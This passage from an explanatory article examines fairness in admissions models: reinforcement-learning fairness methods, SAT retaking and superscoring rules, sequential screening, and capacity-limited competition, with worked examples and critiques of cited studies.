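new reward = original reward + α × correction(score, decision, group)

The learner runs the current policy, divides each group into quarters, and compares each quarter of A with the corresponding quarter of B. It then adjusts the correction to bring their rewards closer together. The top quarter of A has an average true score of about 9.3, and the top quarter of B about 6.3. The learner therefore comes to assign about the same value to applicants near the top of either group, although those from B are much less likely to succeed. That goal is defensible, but the college has to choose it because it doesn't follow from the data.

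For the second term, the method adjusts each group's cost of gaining a point. It makes a small random change to the costs, reruns the simulation and keeps the change if it brings the two groups' futures closer together. It ended up lowering the cost for B, which the authors compare to subsidised education. The changes affect the scores the college sees but not each applicant's chance of success. Nobody in the simulation has to fund the reduction.

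After both adjustments, ordinary PPO or DQN trains on the altered rewards, and the cycle starts again.

The proof covers the process on which the method computes d, which includes the corrected rewards. Whether the groups are also equal under the original rewards has to be tested by experiment, and at the published settings they are not. If the college admits everyone, it earns an average of 0.7 per A applicant and 0.4 per B applicant.

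### Does the college admit almost everyone?

A college can reach a recall of 1.00 by admitting every applicant, so recall is hard to interpret without the number of admissions. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues report that all methods regularly admit applicants from group A, but only Bisimulator and ELBERT-PO admit equal numbers from groups A and B.

The settings imply that these numbers are very high. Success is partly luck, so the college can't know which 40 percent of the B applicants with a score of 5 will succeed. To avoid rejecting any who would, it has to admit everyone in B with that score. Even at a score of 3, one applicant in five would succeed. For recall to round to 1.00, the college can reject only about 1 or 2 percent of B.

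Under the published rewards, admitting everyone also maximizes return. Admitting an applicant whose chance of success is q gives an average reward of q, while rejecting her gives −q. No applicant can contribute more than her own q over a whole run, and admitting everyone gains q from each of them. Fairness and return therefore don't conflict in this experiment. A learner trained only to maximize return should also have admitted everyone, and it is unclear why PPO didn't.

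The reported returns don't fit the published settings either. With a recall of 1.00 in both groups, Bisimulator incurs almost no penalties, so its return should equal the number of successful students it admits. For 1,000 applicants with an average success chance of 0.55, that is about 550, but the reported figure is 192. PPO's return should be roughly 130, far below Bisimulator's, yet the two reported returns are almost identical. Some setting used in the actual runs seems to differ from the published list. Until this is resolved, the near-equal returns are weak evidence that fairness does not reduce the college's return.

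A real college has limited places and teaching staff, and each admission uses some of both. *Sequential Cohort Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) trains admissions policies for a university and penalizes them for admitting too many students for the available resources. The learned policy became more selective as the penalty rose, and the paper concludes that the number of admissions is itself a choice for the institution. With such a penalty, a college would no longer be able to achieve perfect recall for both groups without being penalized for the extra admissions.

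### How much of the gap comes from budgets

An applicant's budget can run out only if the applicant comes up repeatedly, and few do in this simulation. A college that admits everyone considers each of the 1,000 people exactly once in 1,000 steps, so their remaining budgets never matter. If the college instead admits every A applicant and no B applicant, it makes about 640 decisions about the 500 members of B, and only a little over a third of those members come up more than once. Bisimulator's policy is close to admitting everyone, while PPO's is closer to admitting only A applicants.

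As the paper describes it, the college sees only an applicant's group and score, so it can't lower its standards as budgets run down. Training used PPO with γ = 0.99, so a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1 percent of an immediate one.

Starting scores alone can explain much of the recall gap. If nobody could raise a score and the college admitted everyone with a score of 6 or more, recall would be 1.00 for A and about 0.40 for B, with scores rounded to whole numbers. PPO's 0.22 is below that 0.40, and the classifier's 0.53 is above it. Measuring what budgets add would require giving both groups the same true scores or rerunning the simulation with budgets that refill after every decision. The three-round example does both, though only on paper, and recall for B falls from 87.5 to 75 percent over the three rounds.

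### What the burden figures measure

If a college admits everyone as they are, social burden as Milli and colleagues define it is zero. Bisimulator's figures are 1.32 for group A and 1.18 for group B, so they must measure something else, probably the costs applicants actually incur. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues describe their measure as the average cost of getting admitted for individuals in each group, and, unlike Milli and colleagues, they don't restrict it to qualified applicants.

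If the average covers only admitted applicants, PPO's figure of 1.83 for B rests on few people, which would help explain its wide interval (1.41 to 2.25). Lower spending can also reflect a smaller budget. Under Bisimulator, B spends less than A (1.18 against 1.32), but B starts with half as much money. A college that concluded from this difference that B had an easier time would be making the mistake that Milli and colleagues' hypothetical cost was meant to prevent.

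Lowering group B's cost of raising a score doesn't seem to have contributed much to the drop in its burden. A version of Bisimulator with PPO that corrects rewards but leaves costs unchanged had the same recall in both groups and a burden of 1.16 ± 0.02 for B, no higher than the full method's 1.18 ± 0.01. The drop from PPO's 1.83 therefore came with the change in whom the college admits.

### From simulated to real applicants

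The learned policies take each applicant's group as an input, so they can in effect apply a separate cutoff to each group. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and cite earlier work that found that hiding group membership from an algorithm does little to make it fair. Hu and colleagues' model does not allow separate cutoffs. If a college may use them, separate cutoffs remove every error from a single round of the running example without reinforcement learning.

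All the applicants are synthetic. The score and budget distributions use round numbers, and the authors acknowledge that their simplified problems may miss real complexities. ML-fairness-gym's FAQ recommends using such simulations to find patterns to look for in the real world, and combining them with real data and field tests. Here, the pattern would be qualified applicants from poor families who reach the cutoff on an early application but fall short on a later one, with no change in their grades or unaided scores.

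A real college would also struggle to measure its own recall because, unlike in a simulation, it can't check whether the applicants it rejected would have succeeded. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) includes this problem in a different admissions environment, modelled on ENEM, Brazil's national exam. The decision-maker selects students for a preparatory programme and sees exam results only for those it selects. Being selected, or passing the current exam, raises a student's chance of passing the next one.

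In those tests, PPO and ELBERT were among the methods with the highest rewards. The two methods with the smallest gap between groups were SELLF, the paper's own method, and a version of an existing method with access to the missing results. Neither brought the gap below the target of 0.05. Bisimulator's perfect recall comes from an environment without this difficulty.

### Other links between one decision and the next

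Budgets are only one way a college's decision today can affect its later decisions. In the ENEM environment, today's decision affects later ones through the student's preparation. A college may also retrain its model on data from applicants who responded to the previous model. The model and the applicants then both change over time, and the consequences can be hard to foresee. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) studies this kind of retraining.

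Retraining could work badly when applicants have finite budgets. In the three-round example, a college that studied the round 1 results would learn that one in six applicants scoring exactly 75 was unqualified. If it raised its cutoff in response, it would be correcting for money that many applicants had already spent.

Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) observe in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* that earlier work concentrates on one-shot decisions or repeated encounters with the same classifier. Real applicants often face a series of different classifiers. Huang and colleagues model people who pass through several levels, each harder and more rewarding than the last, and who choose at each level between improving and gaming.

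## Retaking a test and passing several stages on one budget

An applicant who takes the SAT in spring can retake it in autumn, so she has to decide how to divide her time and money between the two attempts. The value of the second attempt depends on how colleges combine the scores. Goodman, Gurantz and Smith (2020), in *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps*, report that nearly 75 percent of four-year colleges that use SAT scores say they consider only an applicant's highest scores. Over 80 percent of those colleges use the *superscore*, which is the sum of her best section scores, even if they come from different days. The alternative is *single sitting*, which is her best total from one day.

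Suppose an applicant's preparation would earn her an average of 600 in both mathematics and verbal, and luck moves each section score with a standard deviation of 30 points. In spring she scores 640 in mathematics and 560 in verbal, a total of 1200. With superscoring, she keeps the 640, and any verbal score above 560 in autumn raises her total. If she retakes the test without studying further, she gains 43 points on average. If only her best single sitting counts, she has to beat 1200 in one day, and her average gain is only 17 points.

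Suppose this happens to one applicant from each group, and measure the cost of a retake as the gain in points that would just make it worthwhile. If the cost is 10 points for A and 30 for B, only A retakes under single sitting, and A can expect a final score of 1217 to B's 1200. Under superscoring, both retake and both can expect 1243. But if a retake costs B 50 points, she takes the test once under either rule, and superscoring widens the gap from 17 points to 43. Superscoring can therefore help or harm a disadvantaged applicant relative to others, depending on whether it makes a retake worth the cost to her.

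### The two-stage model

Ling, Sen and Ziani (2026), in *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions*, also let the applicant choose how much to study. Their model runs as follows:

1. She divides her study time between maths and verbal. Her score in each section rises with her ability and her study, though each further hour adds less, and luck then moves it up or down.
2. She sees her scores.
3. She either stops or studies more and takes the test again. Whatever she learned before the first test still counts.

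She retakes if, with the best choice of additional study e₂,

expected final score − β[c(e₂) + C] ≥ first score

where c(e₂) is the cost of the additional study, C is the fixed cost of a retake, and β, at most 1, discounts costs that come later. Both costs are lower for wealthier students. C covers things like transport and time off work as well as the fee. Ling and colleagues describe wealth as the student's budget, but in the model it only affects these costs. The student never runs out of money, unlike the applicants in the three-round example.

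A student who faces a higher retake cost studies harder before the first test, because she is less likely to take it again. Superscoring leads students to prepare less for the first test than they would under single sitting, because a good result in one section still counts if they do badly in the other.

The rules also affect what a student studies between tests. Each subject has a target score, beyond which another hour of study is not worth it. If she was lucky and scored above her maths target, superscoring gives her no reason to study more maths, so she studies only verbal. Under single sitting, she needs to do well in both subjects again on the same day, so she keeps studying both.

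If every hour of study is equally burdensome, superscoring reduces total study, though it raises submitted scores as long as luck matters enough. If each further hour is more burdensome than the last, superscoring can raise or lower total study.

Ling and colleagues use the term *Access Premium* for the difference in expected score between two equally able students, only one of whom can retake the test. That student could study as much as the other, retake without further preparation, and still have a higher expected score because of luck. In practice she may study less at first because she has a second chance, so the proof holds only if the effect of luck is large relative to what she loses by studying less.

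They also prove that superscoring widens the score gap between rich and poor students of equal ability. The proof assumes that each group's number of attempts stays the same when the rule changes. In the example above, that assumption fails when a retake costs B 30 points, because she retakes only under superscoring.

Their main argument for superscoring is that it helps students who find it hard to prepare for two subjects at once. If the cost is the square of the effort, preparing one unit of maths and one of verbal together costs 4, but preparing them one after the other costs 2. A student could prepare maths for the first test and verbal for the second, so some able students with few resources would apply under superscoring but not under single sitting. A college would prefer superscoring if there were enough of these students.

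This argument doesn't follow from the model as written. Since earlier study carries over, a student under a single-sitting policy can also learn maths first and verbal later, then do well in both on the second test at the same cost. Students also have no reason to skip the first test, because the model includes no fee for it and they can take it without studying. The argument would be stronger if students forgot their maths between the two tests.

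### How much luck adds

This calculation isolates luck by assuming that applicants do not improve between attempts and that luck is independent across sections and dates. The better of two draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s is on average s/√π, or about 0.56s, above the mean. If each of two sections has a standard deviation of 30 points, superscoring two attempts adds an average of 17 points per section, or 34 in total. If only the best single sitting counts, the gain depends on the standard deviation of the total, which is 30√2, or about 42, rather than 60, because good luck in one section often offsets bad luck in the other. The better of two totals is on average 24 points above the mean.

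| Number of attempts | Expected gain, single sitting | Expected gain, superscoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 34 |
| 3 | 36 | 51 |
| 5 | 49 | 70 |

An applicant who can't retake the test gains nothing under either rule. Under superscoring, an applicant who takes it twice gains about 30 points from luck, which is about as much as careful studies attribute to coaching.

These averages apply to someone who retakes the test regardless of her first score. An applicant whose first total is 42 points below her usual level gains 46 points on average from a second attempt under single sitting, while one whose first total is 42 points above it gains less than 4. Retaking therefore helps more after an unlucky first attempt than after a lucky one, and an unlucky applicant who can't afford to retake has to keep her low score.

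### Simulated applicants and three corrections

Ling and colleagues simulated 10,000 students, using 2025 College Board data on scores and family income. The college admits the 500 with the highest final scores, and the 500 with the highest ability count as qualified. Of the qualified students, 25 come from the poorest of five wealth groups and 232 from the richest. Under superscoring, 47 percent of the poorest group retake the test, compared with 95 percent of the richest.

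They tested three corrections:

- The *Full-Information Score Correction* (FISC) deducts the amount that luck is expected to add for a given number of attempts. With the figures above, that would be 34 points for anyone who took the test twice.
- The *Variance Tax* uses a weighted average of the better and worse results. With a weight of 0.75 on the better one, totals of 1240 and 1160 count as 1220.
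- The *Contextual Correction* deducts a different amount from each wealth group, chosen so that qualified applicants face roughly the same risk of rejection in every group.

The last column of the table combines the paper's rejection rates with its group sizes.

| Rule | Qualified applicants rejected, poorest group | Qualified applicants rejected, richest group | Poorest group's share of places | All qualified applicants rejected (of 500) |
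|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sitting | 76.0% | 8.2% | 1.2% | 73 |
| Superscoring | 76.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% | 76 |
| Variance Tax | 64.0% | 5.6% | 1.8% | 58 |
| FISC | 52.0% | 9.5% | 2.8% | 70 |
| Contextual Correction | 16.0% | 15.1% | 6.0% | 69 |

Single sitting gives the same 76 percent that Ling and colleagues blame on superscoring. When they varied the amount of luck and the discounting of later costs, the figure averaged 76.4 percent under single sitting and 68.4 percent under superscoring. The simulations therefore give no reason to think that switching to single sitting would help the poorest applicants.

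Only the Contextual Correction gives the poorest group at least 5.0 percent of places, which is its share of qualified applicants. It also rejects slightly fewer qualified applicants overall than either standard rule. The Variance Tax makes the fewest errors overall but does little for the poorest group. That group has 25 qualified students, so each one represents 4 percentage points. The tax admits three who would otherwise be rejected, and FISC admits six.

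The size of the gap depends heavily on the inputs. Scores in the simulation run from 0 to 1, and a retake costs 100 × $60 ÷ family income. That is 0.30, or 360 SAT points, for a family with $20,000 a year and 29 points for a family with $250,000, though many students from poor families can get the fee waived. The simulation also includes a baseline chance of retaking that rises from 10 percent for the poorest student to 90 percent for the richest, so much of the difference in retake rates is assumed. Luck has a standard deviation of 0.28, which would be 167 points per section if it is on the same scale as the scores.

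FISC can also leave an applicant's score too low. Suppose she retakes only when her first total is below her usual level. Under superscoring, she ends up 17 points above that level on average, so a deduction of 34 leaves her 17 points below it. An applicant who stops after a lucky first attempt has no points deducted. Ling and colleagues write that FISC deters students from retaking in the hope of good luck, but their simulation doesn't test this, because it applies the deduction to students who had already made their choices under superscoring.

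The Contextual Correction amounts to a separate cutoff for each wealth group, which Hu and colleagues' model rules out. The college would need to know each applicant's wealth group and estimate how qualified applicants in each group score, including those it has rejected.

### Counting the best score, the average or only the first

Vigdor and Clotfelter (2003), in *Retaking the SAT*, treated retaking as a search problem, in which an applicant keeps taking the test as long as the expected improvement is worth the cost. Using data on applicants to three selective universities, they concluded that counting only the highest score gives applicants a large incentive to retake the test. This puts applicants at a disadvantage if they face high costs, value admission less, or are pessimistic about their own ability. A pessimist who scores badly assumes the score is accurate and sees little point in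 trying again.

Writing in The American Prospect, Vigdor proposed using the average or the most recent score, so that a retake would carry some risk. He noted that most law schools at the time averaged applicants' entrance test scores, and that retaking was much less common there. Law school applicants differ from high-school students in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that averaging discourages retakes. Averaging also hurts unlucky applicants, since someone who first scores 40 points below her usual level would recover only 20 points on average by taking the test again.

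Kannan, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Best vs. All*, ask what happens if colleges see every score. In their model students are either High or Low types, and the college wants only High types. The test gives the right result with probability α. One group can take it once and the other up to twice, but the groups are equally able. If students report only their best result, those who fail the first time take the test again if they can. With α = 0.8, the error rates are as follows:

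| | Best result counts, one attempt | Best result counts, up to two attempts | All results reported, either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| High types rejected | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| Low types admitted | 20% | 36% | 20% |

When students must report all their results, the college in equilibrium chooses to use only the first, because the second adds no useful information given how students behave. This removes the difference between the groups and improves accuracy. If 40 percent of applicants are High types and the groups are the same size, High types make up 73 percent of those admitted instead of 68 percent.

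Students who can take the test only once are no more likely to get in than before. The groups become equal only because the other group loses its second chance, including High types who scored low by chance the first time. The model does not limit the number of places. If it did, this change might free some for the disadvantaged group.

The result is also weaker when students can take the test more than twice. Other equilibria then exist, and according to the slides for *Best vs All*, they reduce the inequality compared with counting the best score but don't remove it. The college does at least as well in these equilibria as when it uses only the first score, so it might not prefer the equal outcome.

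In all these models, the best rule depends on what happens between attempts. Kannan and colleagues assume that ability stays fixed, so ignoring the second score loses little. But if students learn between tests, the first score is out of date. Ling and colleagues include learning. They point out that *Admission policies with exam retakes* (Rios, 2026) uses administrative data to examine the trade-off between efficiency and equity but treats study effort as fixed. It therefore can't show whether a new rule would lead students to prepare less for their first test.

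### Who retakes and what they gain

Goodman and colleagues used College Board records on nearly 14 million students who finished high school between 2006 and 2014. Of these students, 54 percent took the SAT more than once. Students from families with incomes below $50,000 were 21 percentage points less likely to retake it than high-income students. Black, Hispanic and Native American students were 9 percentage points less likely to retake it than white students, and Asian American students were 12 percentage points more likely.

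Fees are only part of the explanation. Among students who used a fee waiver for their first test, 53 percent did not take a second, although it would also have been free. As Vigdor pointed out, a waiver doesn't make up for lost wages or free time. Students who first took the SAT in their final year of school also had few test dates left for a retake. Over 40 percent of Black, Hispanic and Native American students did so, compared with just over 20 percent of white and Asian American students.

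Students who retake a test may be more motivated than those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups could exaggerate the benefit of retaking. Goodman and colleagues avoided this problem by using students' preference for round-number scores. A student who scored 1490 on the SAT, which then had a maximum of 2400, was slightly more likely to retake it than one who scored 1500, although the two were otherwise almost identical. On average across all multiples of 100, students who scored just below one were 0.9 percentage points more likely to retake. Dividing the difference in later outcomes by this difference in retaking gives the estimated effect of a retake on students who tried again because they had just missed a round number.

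The second total was 46 points higher than the first on average, and the superscore after two attempts was 88 points higher. The 46-point rise suggests that students learned something or became more familiar with the test. The extra gain from superscoring gives a rough check on how much luck affects scores. If every student's expected score rose by the same amount, luck with a standard deviation of about 37 points per section would produce that extra gain. The figure would be somewhat lower if some students improved more than others. This is close to the 30 points assumed above and far from 167.

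Retaking raised enrolment at four-year colleges by 13 percentage points overall and by 30 points among low-income students, most of whom would otherwise have gone to two-year colleges. It had little effect on high-income students. Retaking hardly changed applications to the colleges where enrolment rose, so higher scores probably improved the chance of admission.

Goodman and colleagues then estimated the effect of equal retake rates. Low-income students are 20.6 percentage points less likely to retake than high-income students, and retaking raises their enrolment by 29.9 points, so equal retake rates would raise it by about 6 points. That is a quarter of the 24.9-point enrolment gap between low-income and high-income test takers. However, the low-income students who retook because of a round number did so 1.4 times on average, so a single retake each might close only 18 percent of the gap.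 Because many students never take an entrance exam, equal retake rates would close at most 10 percent of the income gap among all high-school graduates, and at most 7 percent of the racial gap.

These enrolment estimates are less certain than the score gains. An effect of 13 percentage points comes from an enrolment difference of only about 0.12 percentage points between students on either side of a round number. If missing the number changed enrolment by 0.03 percentage points for some other reason, the estimate would be off by about 3 percentage points. Students just below a round number applied to fewer of the most selective colleges, so Goodman and colleagues think their estimates are, if anything, too low. They also acknowledge that students with a target score may be unusually keen to attend a four-year college.

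In North Carolina, every eleventh-grade student takes the ACT, the main alternative to the SAT, for free during the school day. *College Admissions Testing and Learning about Ability* (Shah, 2026) follows 399,954 of these students from 2015 to 2018. Of those eligible for free or reduced-price lunch, 31 percent also took the SAT, compared with 55 percent of the rest. Among students at the same school with similar earlier results, the difference was still 9 percentage points.

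The gap between the two groups, converted to the SAT scale, was 142 points on the first ACT and 154 points on each student's best score. In a simple simulation, giving both groups the same rate of additional testing and the same gains from it reduced the gap in best scores by 5 percent. Shah had no data on ACT retakes, so the true effect is probably larger. Goodman and colleagues estimate a 9 percent reduction in a similar exercise. Most of the income gap in scores is already present the first time students take a test.

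Pessimism also seems to affect groups differently. Shah predicted each student's first ACT score from earlier results and compared it with the actual score. Better-off boys were more likely to take another test if they had scored above the prediction. Girls and disadvantaged students did not respond this way.

Higher scores don't necessarily lead to better outcomes later. Frisancho, Gallegos and González used fifteen years of Chilean records to compare applicants who narrowly missed the cutoff for their preferred university programme with those who narrowly made it. A near miss increased retaking by 44 percent. Retakers' scores rose by 0.27 standard deviations and their placements improved, but they graduated at the same rate as comparable applicants, from programmes with similar earnings. In the American study by Goodman and colleagues, retaking often meant attending a four-year college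 instead of a two-year one, a bigger change than in Chile. They could follow only the first three cohorts long enough to measure graduation, and their estimates were too imprecise to show whether the benefit lasted.

The estimates also describe what happens when a few more students retake and everyone else behaves as before. *Retaking in High Stakes Exams* finds that in Turkey, retakers raise the cutoffs for others, and that limiting retakes would make all applicants better off in expectation.

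### Passing one test after another

Some applicants have to pass several tests in sequence, such as a file screening and then a subject exam. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) shows that passing them one at a time can cost less than meeting all the requirements at once, because an applicant who has passed one test no longer has to meet its requirements.

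In their example, an applicant has two features, x₁ and x₂, both starting at 0. She passes the first test if 4x₂ − 3x₁ ≥ 1 and the second if x₁ ≥ 1. For instance, x₁ could represent specialisation in a subject and x₂ breadth. The first test would then favour broad candidates, and the second would measure only specialisation. The cost of a change is the straight-line distance between the old and new profiles.

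If both tests apply at once, the lowest-cost profile that passes is (1, 1), which costs √2, or about 1.41. If the tests apply in sequence, the applicant first moves to (0, ¼) at a cost of ¼ and passes the first test, then moves to (1, ¼) at a cost of 1 and passes the second, for a total of 5/4. Her final profile would fail the first test, but the college doesn't repeat that test. Cohen and colleagues call this a *zig-zag* strategy and show that the saving can be many times larger for other pairs of tests.

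Applicants with a small budget can sometimes pass tests in stages that they couldn't afford to pass all at once. Suppose each applicant has a budget of 1, and each unit of improvement in either feature costs 0.4 for group A and 0.8 for group B. Passing both tests at once takes two units, which cost A 0.8 and B 1.6, so only A can afford it. Passing them one after the other takes 1.25 units, which cost A 0.5 and B exactly 1, so both groups can afford it.

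The saving arises because the first test penalises the feature that the second one requires. If both tests only rewarded higher features, anything an applicant added for the second would leave her still passing the first. Her final profile would then pass both, and she could have moved to it directly for no more money. Many admissions criteria only reward higher features, so zig-zagging may be uncommon. Stages can also save money because an applicant who fails the first test doesn't have to pay to prepare for the second, though the paper doesn't model this simpler saving.

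Cohen and colleagues count applicants as qualified only if they would pass every test without manipulation, so the B applicant who gets through in stages is a false positive, as is the A applicant. To exclude such applicants, the college makes the tests stricter. Cohen and colleagues construct a sequence of tests that admits no unqualified applicants and as many qualified ones as possible, and find that it serves the college better than applying all the tests at once. As with the higher cutoff in the running example, qualified applicants may then have to pay to get through.

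Cohen and colleagues give all applicants the same cost function. If costs differed by group, tests strict enough to keep out every unqualified A applicant would presumably reject some qualified B applicants, as a cutoff of 80 does in the running example.

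## Competition for a fixed number of places

In most of the models so far, the college could admit everyone who reached its cutoff. A college with a fixed number of places ranks applicants by observed score and admits from the top until it is full. It can't choose its cutoff freely, because the cutoff is the score of the last applicant to get in. When applicants raise their scores, the cutoff rises too, so an applicant who raises their score can take a place from someone who didn't.

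### The cutoff that fills the places

Suppose the college in the running example has places for 40 percent of applicants, which is also the share who are qualified. Without manipulation the cutoff is 60, and 40 percent of each group get in. With manipulation, a cutoff σ draws everyone in A with a true score of at least σ − 20 and everyone in B with at least σ − 10. That is 120 − σ percent of A and 110 − σ percent of B. The groups are equal in size, so the places fill when

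½(120 − σ) + ½(110 − σ) = 40

The cutoff settles at 75, and the admission rates are 45 percent for A and 35 percent for B.

Suppose coaching becomes cheaper for A, whose reach grows from 20 points to 30. At a cutoff of 75, 45 percent of applicants would qualify, but there are places for only 40 percent, so the cutoff rises to 80. The admission rates become 50 percent for A and 30 percent for B, although B's cost per point has not changed. A B applicant with a true score of 67 could previously get in for 0.80 but would now have to pay 1.30, so she gives up. One with a true score of 72 still gets in, but pays 0.80 instead of 0.30.

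The table shows averages over all members of each group. The net gain is the admission rate minus spending.

| Reach | Cutoff | Admission rate, A / B | Spending, A / B | Net gain, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 60 | 40% / 40% | 0 / 0 | 0.40 / 0.40 |
| A 20, B 10 | 75 | 45% / 35% | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.30 |
| A 30, B 10 | 80 | 50% / 30% | 0.15 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.25 |

Group A wins extra places through coaching but spends more on it than those places are worth. Cheaper coaching doesn't help A on average, because the additional spending cancels the value of the additional places. With equal groups and evenly spread scores, a group's average net gain depends only on how many points the other group can add to its scores, and falls by 0.005 for each point.

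Coaching in one group could also directly raise the other group's costs. *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (2025) models applicants who buy features from sellers, at prices set by the demand that the classifier creates. If A's families bid up tutors' fees, B's applicants would pay more per point and also face a higher cutoff.

The gap between the groups grows with the stakes. If admission were worth 2 to everyone, both reaches would double, the cutoff would be 90, and the admission rates would again be 50 and 30 percent. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) finds a much more extreme result in a model where quality consists only of effort and luck. As the reward grows, the admission rate of the group with higher costs falls towards zero if the other group is large enough to fill every place. With two groups of equal size and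 places for 60 percent of applicants, nearly all of the low-cost group and about 20 percent of the high-cost group get in. In the running example, differences in true scores keep able B applicants from being shut out in this way, but less so as the stakes rise.

### Rewards that depend on rank

Liu and colleagues call this kind of problem *strategic ranking*. In their model, an applicant with skill rank θ, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, chooses an effort e and gets the score

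v = g(e) · f(θ)

where g rises with effort and f with skill. The college ranks applicants by v and admits each with a probability that depends on her rank. These probabilities have to average ρ, the share of applicants for whom there are places. An applicant's payoff is her chance of admission minus the cost of her effort. The college values higher scores, so effort here is closer to studying than to manipulation.

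If everyone faces the same costs, effort doesn't change who gets in. A more skilled applicant needs less effort to reach any given score, so if a score is worth reaching for a less skilled applicant, it is also worth reaching for a more skilled one. In the running example, if B could also gain 20 points, the cutoff would be 80 and the average applicant would spend 0.10 without changing who gets in.

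The college can still influence how hard applicants work, for example by drawing lots among everyone above a certain rank. The table shows the effect for the functions Liu and colleagues use in their illustrations: f(θ) = 2θ, g(e) = √e and a cost of e², with places for 20 percent of applicants.

| Who enters the lottery | Chance of admission | Average net gain, all applicants | Average score, admitted | Average score, all applicants |
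|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 100% | 0.07 | 1.60 | 0.32 |
| Top 50% | 40% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Everyone | 20% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

A college that cares only about its own students' scores prefers to admit the top 20 percent outright. Applicants do best on average under a lottery for everyone, since nobody then has a reason to work. A government that wants all young people to learn more would prefer the lottery among the top half, because it gives more of them a reason to study. Liu and colleagues also show that with more than two levels of admission probability, some randomness can benefit even the college. This can happen when a few applicants are far more skilled than the rest and the college makes them compete for the best odds.

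They then add a disadvantaged group whose environment yields a lower score for the same skill and effort. As in the running example, highly skilled members of that group have to work harder for the same chance of admission, and in a middle range of skill only advantaged applicants get in. More randomness in admissions narrows the payoff gap between highly skilled members of the two groups. If the distribution of skill meets a certain condition, it also never lowers the disadvantaged group's admission rate.

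In the running example, suppose the college admits, by lottery, 80 percent of those who reach the cutoff. Reaching it is then worth 0.8, so A adds at most 16 points and B at most 8, and the cutoff falls to 62. The admission rates move closer together, to 43.2 percent for A and 36.8 percent for B, and average net gains rise to 0.37 and 0.34. But every qualified applicant now has a 20 percent chance of being rejected in the lottery, and one in five admitted students is unqualified, compared with one in sixteen without it.

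A college system can also confine the lottery to part of the ranking. Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions*, study national exams that assign the best scorers to the best colleges. They propose giving everyone within a range of ranks the same score and assigning their seats at random. Students near the bottom of the range can then expect a better seat. Those near the top can expect a worse one, but they no longer have to compete with the others in the range, and the effort they save can outweigh the loss. The change benefits everyone if it benefits the student at the top of the range.

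According to a model applied to data from Turkey, pooling the lowest 63 percent of scores would raise applicants' utility by about 32 percent without making anyone worse off in expectation. Participants in a laboratory experiment behaved broadly as the model predicted. The model assumes that students can choose their score exactly and that all rank the colleges in the same order, so the 32 percent is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

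### When one applicant's coaching encourages another's

When A's reach grew in the running example, the B applicant at 72 spent more and the one at 67 stopped spending. *Gaming a Selective Admissions System* (Lee and Suen, 2021) works out which of these reactions prevails. In its model, able students always get a high exam score, and other students get one only if they pay for tutoring, which doesn't improve their ability.

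In a simple example, a university has 70 places and 100 applicants, 40 of whom are able and score high without tutoring. If nobody buys tutoring, those 40 get in and 30 places remain for the 60 low scorers, so tutoring raises a low scorer's chance of admission from 50 to 100 percent. If 20 low scorers buy tutoring, only 10 places remain for the other 40, and tutoring would raise the chance of one of them from 25 to 100 percent. Each purchase therefore makes tutoring more attractive to the remaining low scorers.

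With only 20 places, the effect reverses. A high score gives a 50 percent chance of admission if there are 40 high scorers and a 33 percent chance if there are 60, while a low score gives no chance in either case. Each applicant who buys a high score makes buying one less attractive to the next, which limits how many applicants do so.

Adding places can therefore increase tutoring and lower the share of able students in the class. Suppose the cost of tutoring is spread evenly from 0 to the full value of admission. With 20 places, 20 of the 60 less able applicants buy tutoring, and two thirds of those admitted are able. With 40 places, a high score is worth more because it wins a place more often, so about 33 of the less able applicants buy tutoring and the able share falls to 55 percent. Lee and Suen point to Hong Kong, where the number of publicly funded universities rose from two before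 1991 to nine while the number of competing students fell, and where tutoring boomed in the 1990s. The case fits the model, but much else changed in Hong Kong over those years.

Coaching may also begin well before university entrance. A selective high school takes in more able students, so the university initially trusts its high scorers more. This encourages weaker students at the school to buy tutoring, until a high score from there is no stronger evidence of ability than one from elsewhere. In equilibrium, the university still admits the school's high scorers at a higher rate, so families start buying tutoring for the high school's own entrance exam.

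### Competition between colleges

Colleges also compete for students. *The Impact of Competition on Outcomes of Score-Based College Admissions* (Bentley, Sen and Ziani, 2026) models two universities that use the same noisy test. Applicants don't manipulate their scores, and the universities set admission standards rather than a fixed number of places. In one version, a student admitted to both usually chooses the university with the higher cutoff.

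Suppose 90 percent of students admitted to two rival universities choose the one with the higher cutoff. A fifth of all students score at least 80, and one university sets its cutoff at 80. If the other sets its cutoff just below 80, it enrols 2 percent of all students, plus the few who score between the two cutoffs. If it moves its cutoff to just above 80, it enrols almost 18 percent, and their average quality is slightly higher. Its rival then has the same reason to raise its own cutoff. If applicants could buy points, as in the running example, each further point would cost B twice as much as A.

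A change in the test can switch which university has the higher cutoff. Suppose one university gives 90 percent of its weight to academic preparation, the other weighs academic and soft skills equally, and each looks for students one standard deviation above average on its own measure. By Bentley and colleagues' formula, the academic university has the higher cutoff as long as the test gives academic preparation less than about 67.5 percent of its weight. Above that, the test suits the academic university so well that the university can accept lower scores than its rival. It then loses most of the students whom both admit, so a test better suited to its purposes can leave it with weaker students.

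Limited places may also affect which test an institution chooses. *Selection Procedures in Competitive Admission* (2025) finds that competing institutions with tight capacity choose harder tests than those with more room, because they care only about the quality of the few applicants they admit.

### Learning a rule when the cutoff moves

Applicants don't know this year's cutoff when they prepare, so they may go by last year's. If last year's was 90 in the running example, only 25 percent of applicants reach 90 this year, and the college has to lower the cutoff to 60 to fill its places. The A applicants who paid to rise from 75 to 90 didn't need to spend anything. If next year's applicants aim for exactly 60, those with true scores above 60 fill every place, and all the money spent on reaching 60 is wasted.

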